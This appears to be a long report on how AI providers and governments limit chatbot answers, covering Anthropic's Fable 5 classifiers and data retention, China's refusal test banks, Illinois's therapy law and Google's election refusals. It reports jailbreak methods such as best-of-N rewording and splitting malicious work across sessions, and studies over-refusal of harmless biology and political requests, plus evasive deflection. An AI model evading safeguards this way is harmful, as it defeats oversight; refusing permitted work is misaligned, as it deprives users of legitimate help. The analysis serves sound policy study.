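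Anthropic also limits what the answers reveal. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026) notes that developers never receive the model's raw reasoning, only a summary or nothing. Another feature stops copiers from editing earlier parts of a conversation to draw the reasoning out. Anthropic says its current techniques cut the amount of data copiers collected by 90% to 99%. If so, a copier would need 10 to 100 times as many questions to collect the same amount, which would be expensive but not impossible. Each question in such a campaign may look harmless on its own, so the company has to look for patterns across many requests. This is one reason it keeps requests for 30 days.

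### A hidden restriction on AI research

The system card lists a fourth category, frontier AI development, that the launch announcement leaves out. It covers work such as building the systems that train large language models and designing specialised chips for them. Anthropic says it is concerned that Fable 5 could speed up rival developers who build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards, but admits it is unsure how severe this danger is. The company also has a commercial interest in not helping competitors, and its terms of service already forbid them from using Claude to develop competing models.

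According to the system card's changelog, Anthropic changed this safeguard on 11 June, two days after launch. In a narrow set of cases, the first version could alter a request and steer the model away from helping without telling the user. After strong criticism, Anthropic switched to the visible fallback used in the other categories. According to the changelog, it also removed a word from the system card to make clear that this safeguard no longer differed in kind from the others.

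A visible fallback is much better for users than a hidden one. A researcher who gets a poor answer from a system that may be secretly limiting its answers cannot tell whether the idea was bad, the model was weak or a safeguard interfered. The proposal to give plausible but false answers to dangerous biology questions has the same problem. Attackers can learn from a visible fallback which questions trigger the classifier, but honest users need the same information to know when to look elsewhere.

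### Six months of changes

Fable 5 stayed online for only three days. On 12 June the US government issued an export-control order over national security concerns, and Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5. InfoQ cites reports that Amazon's security team had told the White House about a jailbreak. Anthropic had reported at launch that outside testers spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty, a programme that pays people for finding flaws, without finding a universal jailbreak, although the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic had also said that completely preventing universal jailbreaks was probably impossible.

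The models were back by 1 July. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new classifier blocked the technique behind the order in over 99% of cases. Almost all biology questions remained restricted, and the complaints about caterpillars and mitochondria date from then.

On 7 August Anthropic announced the rewritten biology rules, which reduced biology fallbacks to the weaker model by about 85% in its tests. Fable 5 could now help people interpret laboratory results, understand symptoms and study biology, and could give doctors more support. Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development, because virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed restricted. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) cites an observer who joked that the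 model still refused to answer basic questions about human reproduction.

Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reports 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions and roughly 60% fewer per session on cybersecurity for some users. The biology figure matches the one from August, so it may describe the same improvement. Opus 5.5, released later that month, had stricter biology safeguards than earlier Opus models, so restrictions had spread to the product line meant to receive the questions Fable flagged.

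In November Anthropic released Fable 5.2, which in early testing blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. Blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. If the August and September biology figures describe the same improvement, and the November reduction was in addition to it, about 9 of every 100 biology fallbacks at launch would remain ($100 \times 0.15 \times 0.6$). This estimate is rough because the company measured the reductions on different models and possibly on different mixes of questions.

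According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page from late November, flagged biology questions still go to Opus 5 and flagged cybersecurity questions to Opus 4.8, although Opus 5.5 is more capable than either. The company's tests suggest that Opus 5.5 would offer little protection as a fallback because it performs almost as well as the restricted model, Mythos 5.2. With its safeguards disabled, Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, compared with 89.6% for Mythos 5.2. On a protein design test, Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%. Anthropic therefore has to keep older models in service for restricted questions, and people who ask those questions fall further behind everyone else with each release.

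### Why most flagged questions are harmless

When harmful questions are rare, most of the questions that even an excellent classifier flags are harmless. Suppose people ask 10 million questions and 100 of them are harmful. A classifier that catches 99% of the harmful questions will flag 99 of them. If it also flags 0.5% of the harmless ones, it will produce about 50,000 false positives, so only about one in 500 flagged questions will be harmful.

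The table uses invented numbers to illustrate what a developer can gain by changing the classifier. It compares this classifier with two others that make 85% fewer false positives. One catches as many harmful questions as this classifier, and the other catches slightly fewer.

| Harmful questions caught | Harmless questions flagged | Harmful questions missed | False positives | Flags that are harmful |
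|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.5% | 1 | 50,000 | 1 in 506 |
| 99% | 0.075% | 1 | 7,500 | 1 in 77 |
| 95% | 0.075% | 5 | 7,500 | 1 in 80 |

The second classifier is a pure improvement on the first. The third spares 42,500 more harmless questions than the second but lets through four more harmful ones. That is obviously worthwhile if the four merely embarrass the company, and obviously not if one of them helps start an epidemic, but figures about false positives alone would look almost the same in either case. Anthropic says that the August classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, and that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's. To check this, outsiders would need to know the rate of harmful questions the classifier misses.

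A 99% catch rate also gives limited protection against an attacker who keeps trying. If each rewording had an independent 1% chance of getting through, 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and a hundred suspicious questions from one account should attract attention. Anthropic therefore aims to make jailbreaks take so much time and resources that it can detect them before anyone uses them widely.

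The calculation treats every question as either harmful or harmless, but Anthropic recognises two kinds in between. It deliberately restricts dual-use questions, and it also restricts a "safety margin" of closely related questions that are very likely benign. It counts only the second kind as false positives. A vaccine researcher's question about growing a virus is dual-use, so blocking it counts as correct. The 85% reduction in fallbacks mostly helped patients, students and doctors, and changed little for this researcher.

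### What the restrictions cost

Anthropic reported at launch that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback. That average is a poor guide to any one user's rate, since most people ask Claude about code, contracts or holidays. A virologist, for example, might have had a fallback in almost every session.

The harm was probably small for a school question, which Opus 4.8 could answer well. NDTV Profit also mentions a user who asked for the ten biggest unanswered questions in cancer research, a request that a stronger model might have handled better. Constantin adds that some sessions stopped mid-task. This can be worse than one bad answer, because people use Fable 5 for jobs that run for hours.

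Claude's reported refusals while the CDC was tracing the cruise-ship outbreak are more troubling. A public-health agency has about as good a reason as anyone to ask about pathogens, and it needs the answers quickly. Better classifier rules would help only partly, because someone planning an outbreak might ask similar questions.

Cybersecurity blocks also affect ordinary programming. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a post on a software blog, cites Anthropic's published comparison of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model. Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because the cyber safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to security. The post also reports that in Anthropic's tests of attacks on the system, every successful attack ran on the fallback model. A fallback can therefore send a user to a model that is easier to manipulate,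 even if it is less useful to an attacker.

Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

### A question about soap

In September, Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick, two biologists based in Britain, tested what a researcher could get elsewhere (*Asking open models about molecular biology*, bede.im, 2026). They asked several models to research saponin, a soap-like plant chemical. Laboratories use it to break open human cells in a patient's sample so that they can remove the human DNA and identify the microbes. The biologists asked how saponin acts on cell membranes and why the method works best in very salty liquid.

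Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, all answered: Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.3 and MiMo-V2.6-Pro. Quick, an expert on the subject, graded their reports between 60% and 85%, depending on the model and how much effort it was set to use. Opus 5 also answered and got 75%. The open-weight reports cost 4 to 99 cents each, and Opus 5's cost $2.15.

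The test used only one question, and the man who wrote it also graded the answers, so the ranking of the models means little. The refusal is more informative. The question concerns a routine diagnostic method, and it is hard to see what a poisoner would gain from the answer. Fable 5.2 sends flagged biology questions to Opus 5, so someone who asked it this question in Anthropic's app would presumably have received a good answer even if the classifier had flagged it. Constantinides and Quick reached the models through an outside service and got only the refusal.

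The test is weaker evidence that Anthropic's restrictions are pointless. A restriction on Claude prevents harm only if attackers cannot get equally good help from another model, and on this question they could. But the test included neither Fable 5 nor Mythos 5, and Anthropic is concerned about harder work that it believes other models cannot do.

### Anthropic's defence

Anthropic argues that in June it could either release a heavily restricted model or have no public model for weeks or months. Programmers and analysts got Fable 5 at once, and biologists could keep using Opus. The dates partly support this argument, because the better biology classifier arrived two months after launch, although the models were offline for part of that time. A person whose question falls back to last month's best model is also no worse off than last month. The argument is weaker for the refusal by Opus 5.5,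 which left the user with no answer.

The company also points to the dual-use problem, with examples such as captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed from toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic adds that skilled attackers present dangerous work as ordinary research, and cites an American intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain biological and chemical weapons programmes.

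How much caution is justified depends on what the model can do. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known biological or chemical weapons. It judged that the model did not reach its next threshold, the ability to replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. The evidence comes from small exercises. In one on chemical weapons, seven chemists used the model and three used only the internet. Testers found that the model gave specialist advice in a few areas but made arithmetic errors and stated invented quantities as confidently as real ones.

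Anthropic put Mythos 5.2 below the same threshold in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agrees with that decision but complains that the company hasn't made clear what result would have changed it. The same judgments also determine how much of biology Anthropic restricts for ordinary users.

### Who gets the unrestricted model

Like OpenAI, Anthropic offers trusted access. Mythos 5 went first to members of Project Glasswing, which gives the company's models to defenders of important software. For biologists, Anthropic planned a version of Fable 5 that removes the biology and chemistry safeguards but keeps the cyber safeguards. This division is sensible because biologists rarely need help with hacking.

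Biologists had to wait for looser safeguards, which the Life Sciences Verification Program now gives approved professionals on several Claude models. In August, Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* described what the company's own scientists had achieved with Mythos and Opus models, but acknowledged that life sciences research tasks were blocked in its most capable model. In September, IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, described the program as invite-only. By November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invited organisations doing useful work in biomedicine or cybersecurity to apply.

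Businesses that haven't joined the verification programme can still use Mythos 5.2, the strongest model, through Claude Security, which scans code for flaws. Anthropic restricts the task instead of vetting the person, so these businesses can't ask the model whatever they like.

Anthropic makes most of the decisions. It writes the rules, trains the classifier, sets the boundary and approves the applicants. The US government also has influence. Anthropic said at launch that it would widen access to Mythos 5 in consultation with the government, and the export-control order then cut off access to even the restricted version. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records that a set of US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved it. Project Glasswing had earlier expanded to about 150 new organisations in more than fifteen countries, so a foreign partner could lose access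 because of a US government decision about a jailbreak in which the partner had no part.

The United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, which might give another government more influence. Hindustan Times reports that the lab has £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind will work with it and hopes to provide trusted access to its models. The lab is meant to speed up work on medicines and vaccines and to stop AI from helping people build biological weapons. It could become an independent check on companies' claims about what their models can do, but those companies may supply two thirds of its money as well as the models. Its stated aims don't include deciding which researchers elsewhere get access to the models.

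### Models that anyone can download

None of these controls works on an open-weight model. People who run the model on their own computers can leave out any classifier the developer publishes with it, and they can retrain the model to stop refusing. Some protection then has to come after the model has answered. Hindustan Times reports that leading AI companies and scientists have asked the US government to require DNA suppliers to screen orders for dangerous sequences and check their customers. Such a law would apply whichever model an attacker had used.

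A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by removing text on dual-use biology from the training data of several 6.9-billion-parameter models, which are small by current standards. The filtered models had much less knowledge of the subject but performed as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks. The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on up to 300 million tokens (roughly, word fragments) of text related to biological threats. Filtering withstood this far better than safeguards added after training.

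Filtering is less certain to work on a much larger model, which might work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology. Anthropic's virus-shell test gives some reason for concern, because the models did well on a task without specific training for it. One encouraging sign from another field is Anthropic's report that it limited the gains of a large model, Fable 5.2, in certain AI research skills during training without harming related abilities such as programming.

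Filtering also removes the knowledge for everyone, so a vaccine laboratory that downloads the model cannot apply to have it restored. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models can still use dangerous information that appears in the prompt or comes from a search tool, so the laboratory could supply the missing papers itself, as could an attacker who has them.

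## Rules on topics: China's refusal tests, Illinois's therapy law and election questions

Anthropic decided for itself which biology questions Claude Fable 5 would pass to a weaker model. In China, the government chooses the subjects, and companies test whether their chatbots refuse the right questions. An Illinois law restricts one kind of service, therapy. Google stopped its chatbot from answering many election questions, although no law required it to.

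### China's two banks of questions

China's Interim Measures, a 2023 regulation, require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". They prohibit content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Pan and Xu report in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In 2024, 238 services did so.

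TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), usually cited as TC260-003, sets out how companies should carry out the assessment. TC260 is China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. The document's successor, the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and keeps the same sizes and pass rates for the tests of a model's answers (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025).

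Both documents list 31 risks. Eight are classed as violations of socialist core values, including subversion, separatism and harm to the national image, as well as terrorism, pornography and false information. Nine are forms of discrimination, and the rest concern matters such as trade secrets, privacy and unreliable medical information. Neither list names biological weapons, which the 2024 document mentions only in a passage on long-term risks. ChinaTalk's *China’s GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer on a draft of the national standard, calls political censorship the standard's "bottom line".

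A company has to build a keyword list and three banks of test questions:

| Collection | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 10,000 keywords | – | – |
| Questions the model must refuse | 500 | 300 | refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model must answer | 500 | 300 | refuses at most 5% |
| Questions that test the content of answers | 2,000 | 1,000 | at least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |

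The company uses the keyword list to screen training data and users' questions. The list must include at least 200 keywords for each of the eight political and social risks and 100 for each form of discrimination. These minimums account for only 2,500 of the 10,000 keywords, so the company decides how to distribute the rest. It must update the list at least once a week, presumably because people invent new ways to refer to forbidden subjects.

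The bank of questions that the model must answer is meant to penalise blanket refusal. A chatbot that refused everything would get a perfect score on the forbidden questions but fail this test, which allows no more than 15 refusals in 300 questions. The bank must cover sensitive topics, with at least 20 questions each on China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnicity, geography, history and heroic martyrs, and on gender, age, occupation and health. A company therefore can't pass by blocking every question that mentions the government.

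The rules differ for an oracle limited to particular subjects. The developer of a mathematics tutor, for example, may leave Chinese history out of the questions the system must answer, but must then add history to the questions it must refuse.

A chatbot has to answer questions about China's political system, but its answers are also restricted, because the separate content test counts harm to the national image as a fault. The easiest way to satisfy both requirements is to repeat the official account.

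It is not fully clear which of these numbers are binding. In the 2024 document, several of the minimum sizes are worded as recommendations, but the pass rates are compulsory. The 2025 standard puts the refusal rates in an appendix marked "for reference", although its main text requires services to refuse obviously extreme questions and answer all others. In practice the regulator may ask for much more. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* quotes a 2024 *Wall Street Journal* report, based on unnamed sources, that companies had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions and a further 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would decline.

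### What Chinese models refuse

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating most of them in 100 separate conversations. They took the subjects from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked and social media posts that censors had removed. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the five American models refused more than 2.8%.

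A false answer can be worse than a refusal because the user may not notice that it is false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models. But two other Chinese models, BaiChuan and ChatGLM, did about as well as the non-Chinese ones. The accuracy grading agreed with human judgments only 83% of the time.

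The gap in refusals was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that the Chinese models were not simply worse or more likely to refuse in general. Among the Chinese models, ChatGLM refused least and was the only one whose version predated the Interim Measures. Pan and Xu warn that this doesn't prove the regulation caused the refusals, since ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain why it refused less. Their results provide little evidence about the refusal tests in particular, because three of the four Chinese models date from 2023, before TC260 released the tests.

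In the preprint *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the country more precisely. They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, in sets that differed only in the names of the cities and the government. Four Chinese models refused 86.1% of the requests about China, 24.0% of those about a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those about an invented place. Kimi, for example, produced a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city but directed the user to official channels when the request named Chinese cities.

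Refusals also depended more on whether a request involved mobilising people than on whether it criticised the government. The Chinese models refused 59.7% of requests that involved mobilising others and 32.6% of those that only expressed an opinion. They refused more than half of the requests to mobilise people in support of the government. This fits earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors often tolerated criticism but removed posts that might lead to collective action.

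The models were stricter than those censors, however, and refused 42% of requests that criticised the government without organising anyone. Yet when the researchers asked them to classify the requests instead of carrying them out, three of the four correctly labelled 95.2% of such criticism as non-mobilising. Liu and colleagues suggest that companies may refuse too much because they expect a forbidden answer to do them more harm than an unnecessary refusal. Their experiment can't separate this effect from those of safety training or the data.

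A model that refuses so much could pass a test with a 5% limit on refusals, possibly because companies may write the questions and run the test themselves. Suppose a company includes only the minimum 20 questions on China's political system in its bank of 500, and its chatbot refuses 86% of those and 1% of the rest. A sample of 300 would contain about 12 questions on the political system. The chatbot would refuse about 10 of them and 3 of the others, which is within the limit of 15. The standard discourages a chatbot from refusing everything, but it does much less to prevent refusals on any one sensitive subject.

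Evasive answers may also help a chatbot pass, because a test that counts only refusals could treat them as answers. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the models deflected 23% of the political requests without openly refusing, compared with about 2% in English. DeepSeek's models may also have become more evasive. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* reports that V3 gave complete answers to 52% of sensitive questions in Chinese, while the first version of R1, released soon afterwards, did so for only 30%. A later version relied more on stock official phrases.

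Companies can build these limits into the model or into the software around it. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests whether models will help with influence campaigns, found that DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests on harmless political topics and 18% of requests critical of China. For Kimi K3, a filter on the developer's own servers blocked 55 of 200 requests critical of China. Someone who runs a downloaded copy of Kimi K3 would avoid that filter.

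### Refusals by American models

American models show a weaker form of the same pattern. In Liu's experiment, four of them refused 22.9% of the requests about China and none of the otherwise identical requests about a foreign democracy. Chinese regulation can't directly explain the difference.

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) looked at more countries. The Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, asked ten models to write material criticising governments and leaders. The models refused 34% of requests about five countries with restrictive speech laws, such as China and Thailand, and 14% of requests about five freer ones, according to Osmonbekov's *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (2026). Refusals varied widely by model. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to write any of five protest flyers about Xi Jinping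 but wrote all five about Donald Trump, while Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused nothing.

The researchers sent their requests from Australia, where Thailand's law against insulting the king does not apply. Even so, Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning mentioned criminal restrictions or laws of that kind in nearly all of its refusals about Thailand and Cambodia.

A government can influence a model's answers without giving anyone a list of topics. Osmonbekov also describes a study in *Nature* in which researchers trained Llama 2, an American model, on 6,400 examples of news scripted by the Chinese state. The trained model gave a more favourable answer about China than the original in nearly 80% of comparisons. But neither the study nor the Board's report shows that Beijing deliberately manipulated American companies.

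Refusals also need careful interpretation. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused questions in Russian about political figures at very high rates. But some of the refusals in the study were statements that the model had no information about the person, which is how a cautious system should respond.

### Therapy in Illinois

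In August 2025 Illinois adopted the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act. It forbids people and companies to offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and, under certain conditions, notes. They may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients or make treatment decisions on its own, and they must review any treatment plan it drafts. The state's licensing department can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation. Nevada passed a similar law the same year, with penalties of up to $15,000.

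The Illinois law restricts a service more than a subject. Someone can still ask a chatbot what cognitive behavioural therapy is or how antidepressants work. The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy. General chatbots are a difficult case, because a person may confide in one every night for months although its maker has never advertised it as a therapist. A law about what companies offer is easier to enforce against an app called an "AI therapist" than against ChatGPT, even if the conversations are almost the same.

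### Election questions at Google

In December 2023 Google announced that it would restrict the election questions its chatbot, then called Bard, would answer. Google said this was a precaution ahead of the many elections due in 2024. By March 2024 it was applying the restriction in countries holding elections. The chatbot, by then renamed Gemini, replied to restricted questions that it was still learning how to answer them and suggested Google Search.

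The rule blocked easy questions as well as hard ones. *Wired* reported in June 2024 that Gemini would not say who had won the 2020 American presidential election. That question had a settled answer, which Google Search could supply at once, whereas a mistake about a polling date could keep someone from voting. The filter apparently blocked questions by subject, regardless of the chance of error.

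By 2026 at least one Google model, Gemini 3 Flash, was much more willing to discuss politics, as the Oversight Board's tests show. However, the Board tested requests for criticism of leaders, not for information about candidates or voting.

### When would the limits become unnecessary?

Google limited its chatbot's answers to election questions because it feared errors, so better accuracy should eventually make the limit unnecessary. Outsiders can test the chatbot's accuracy by asking it about registration deadlines and polling places and comparing its answers with official information. If the answers are as reliable as the search results Google recommends instead, Google has little reason to keep refusing.

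Better answers alone would not satisfy Illinois's law. A therapist can lose their licence for neglecting professional duties such as confidentiality, a penalty that cannot apply to a chatbot. A chatbot may also tell people what they want to hear, as the earlier experiments on flattery suggest. A company can comply by putting a licensed person in charge, but it then loses much of the saving that made AI therapy attractive.

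China's political rules often restrict answers regardless of their accuracy. A censor would object more to an accurate account of why Liu Xiaobo went to prison than to a confused one, so improving the model doesn't weaken the reason for the limit. The only pressure within China to loosen the limits seems to be economic. Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025) reports that some officials hesitate to regulate chatbots too tightly for fear that China will fall behind.

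The Chinese standard also contains rules unrelated to protecting the Communist Party. It calls for extra safeguards when AI gives medical information or psychological counselling, and treats unhelpful answers in these fields as a safety risk. It is more permissive than Illinois's law on AI counselling, because it allows the practice with suitable safeguards and doesn't require a licensed therapist to do the counselling.

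How much a refusal matters depends partly on where else a person can go. Gemini's users could use a search engine. People in Illinois can see a human therapist if they can afford one and find an appointment. In China, the government blocks Western chatbots and censors domestic search engines, so people there have far fewer alternatives.

### The case for leaving the scope open

Opponents of topic limits argue first that the limits restrict access to knowledge. Pan and Xu point out that refusals do the most harm to users who know least. Someone who already knows about a banned protest may ask about it only to test the chatbot, while someone who has never heard of it loses a chance to learn. Limits also affect everyday questions. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because a nearby inscription praises Mao Zedong.

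Defenders of limits can reply that wrong answers have no value and that some correct ones, such as a recipe for ricin, are dangerous. These are good reasons to refuse requests for poison recipes and reasonable ones to stop an unreliable model from giving voting instructions, but they are poor reasons to withhold the name of an election's winner or a dissident's biography.

Another argument is that the restrictions treat users unequally. The Oversight Board notes that international human rights law protects political criticism, and worries that companies and governments that rely on these models will build the restrictions into their own products. In *An Export We Don't Want*, Board member Suzor argues that the models end up restricting free expression for all users. Someone in Sydney who criticizes the Thai king gets less help than someone there who criticizes King Charles, although neither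 is breaking Australian law.

One reply is that human rights law mainly binds governments, and a company that declines to write a flyer doesn't stop anyone from writing their own. This is fair when people can switch to another chatbot, but less so when the major ones refuse the same requests. Caution might also be justified with a user in Bangkok, who could go to prison for publishing the flyer. A warning would address that risk and leave the decision to the user.

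The broadest objection is distrust of whoever draws up the list. Categories such as "harming the national image" can cover almost any criticism, and a government that starts with terrorism can add its opponents later. The problem also arises outside authoritarian states. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) discusses a policy statement that the US Federal Trade Commission proposed in July 2026, aimed at companies that secretly train models to distort factual answers for ideological reasons. Calvert considers the premise that companies do this speculative, but the Oversight Board's findings real. Even if the Commission is right to worry, it would have to decide which answers count as distorted, and many people would not trust it to do so.

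Even without the list, however, someone would still have to judge which training data to use and which answers to reward. The *Nature* study suggests that these choices can favour a government even when the model never refuses a question. A published list at least gives people something specific to challenge.

A bank of questions that a model must answer, like China's, would be useful in other countries as long as AI companies didn't write the questions. Outside researchers could ask about election results, dissidents, human reproduction and routine laboratory methods, and publish how often each chatbot refuses or evades. They would need to report each subject separately, because an average can hide the fact that a chatbot answers every question about festivals but almost none about protests.

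## Keeping and reading the questions: logs, privacy and reports to police

Refusal tests assess a chatbot one question at a time, and most limits on questions and answers work the same way. A log, or stored record of what people asked and what the system answered, lets an operator read a question alongside everything else that a person or a group of accounts has asked. But courts, police, thieves and the company's own staff may also be able to read it.

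### What a single question doesn't show

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. A system that analyzes the requests together can detect the attack just from one customer repeatedly asking nearly the same thing.

Other attackers divide a task into parts that look harmless. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes an Iranian user who was building spying software. Claude refused nine out of ten of the user's openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the user broke the work into small jobs and spread them over later sessions. In another case, a buyer in Russia used Claude to obtain goods through foreign middlemen,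 apparently for government and defence customers. Each request, such as a price enquiry or a search for suppliers, looked ordinary.

### The scientists Anthropic blocked

The same report, published on 10 September 2026, describes the five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could have supported biological weapons. The first began in May, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made a virus more harmful. Such work is dual-use, so the text alone gave little indication of whether its purpose was harmful. Anthropic became more concerned because the work would take place at a military research institute.

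Its investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The platform disguised its users' location and used a service that stored no conversations. It later began sending sensitive requests to more permissive models from other companies. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

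Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with "adversarial state institutions" and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for misuse. The company does not claim that any of the scientists in its five cases intended harm. "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised," its head of threat intelligence said of the first case, according to Volz in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who read the report before its release, went further than the published evidence when he told Volz that the cases were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers".

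The report makes a reasonable case for keeping records, though a less direct one than Anthropic suggests. In the first case, a classifier flagged the activity, and the wider investigation then showed who was asking and how the accounts were connected. In two other cases, the classifier was designed to let most of the work through, so only the context could give cause for concern. But none of the biology cases involved Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the models for which Anthropic had tightened its rules on records three months earlier.

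### The 30-day rule

Data retention rules set how long a provider keeps questions and answers, and who may read them. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has kept everything customers send to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, along with the models' answers, for 30 days. The rule also covers the later 5.1 and 5.2 versions.

Automated systems scan the stored conversations. By default no employee can read them, but a member of a small approved group may open one that a system has flagged. A second log, which the reviewers cannot alter, records each time a reviewer opens a conversation. Anthropic deletes the conversations after 30 days unless its systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026), the company also promises not to train new Claude models on this data or use it for anything except safety.

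Storing questions for a month is enough to catch most hurried attacks. But an attacker who asked one careful question every six weeks would never have two in storage at the same time, unless the first had already been flagged.

Ordinary Claude subscribers noticed no change, because Anthropic already stored their conversations. The rule mainly affected businesses with zero-retention contracts, under which the provider does not keep their questions and answers. Forrester warned its clients that the rule overrode these contracts, with no way to opt out. Businesses had to use a less capable Claude model to keep their old terms.

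Many businesses objected, especially in regulated industries. Law firms have to control who sees privileged documents, as drug companies do with safety reports. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* lists other complaints, such as businesses having to tell their own customers that another firm now holds their data and rewrite contracts to say so. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* called the rule an "unforced error", since OpenAI and other rivals still offered zero retention. It quotes Aaron Levie, chief executive of the storage company Box, who predicted that Anthropic would change course because "they'll see it in the revenue".

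Forrester also worried about the government. It noted that the 30-day window coincided with a White House order asking companies to share new models with officials before release, and concluded that safety monitoring and "potential government visibility" were now closely linked. The connection is weak, because the order concerns models, not customers' conversations. The more ordinary risk is that officials or litigants ask a court for whatever a company has stored.

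### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Levie was proved right within months, when Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September. It had developed the system with more than 100 customers, including several of the largest American banks. The customer can store the records in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys and access rules. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of these records for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen passwords or attempts to develop cyberweapons. Warnings go to the customer's staff, who decide what to do, and no Anthropic employee has to read the records.

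Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* claims that this gives customers "complete privacy (the same as a zero data retention policy)". That is too strong, because a zero retention policy would leave no records to read afterwards. Under this system the records exist, and a court could order the customer to hand them over. The technology news site The Stack also points out that Anthropic's systems must still be able to monitor them. The new system is still an improvement for a bank that needs its own staff to decide who sees what, and anyone who broke into Anthropic's storage should not find the bank's records there.

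Sending warnings to the customer works well when an employee is misbehaving or someone has stolen a login, but badly when the customer itself is responsible for the misuse. The platform that served the virologists would have received warnings about its own users and could have ignored them. Anthropic limits the system to eligible organisations, which presumably excludes most such platforms, but its announcement does not specify what happens when a customer does not act on a flag.

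The system was due to arrive in phases from autumn 2026. Until it does, eligible customers may use Fable 5 and its successors with zero retention for their internal business, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models* page, updated in November. The classifiers still check each request as it arrives, and Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement if someone misuses it. Some customers therefore have, for now, the terms that Anthropic judged too risky in June. Large banks may be safe enough for this, but the reversal also suggests that commercial pressure affected the decision. The Stack reports that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier.

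### Clio: summaries instead of transcripts

Companies also read logs to learn what people use chatbots for. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the tool that Anthropic later used to study conversations for signs of disempowerment. A model reads every conversation so that analysts don't have to.

1. A model notes facts about each conversation, such as its language and the task the user wanted done. Its instructions tell it to leave out private information.
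2. Software groups the conversations whose descriptions have similar meanings.
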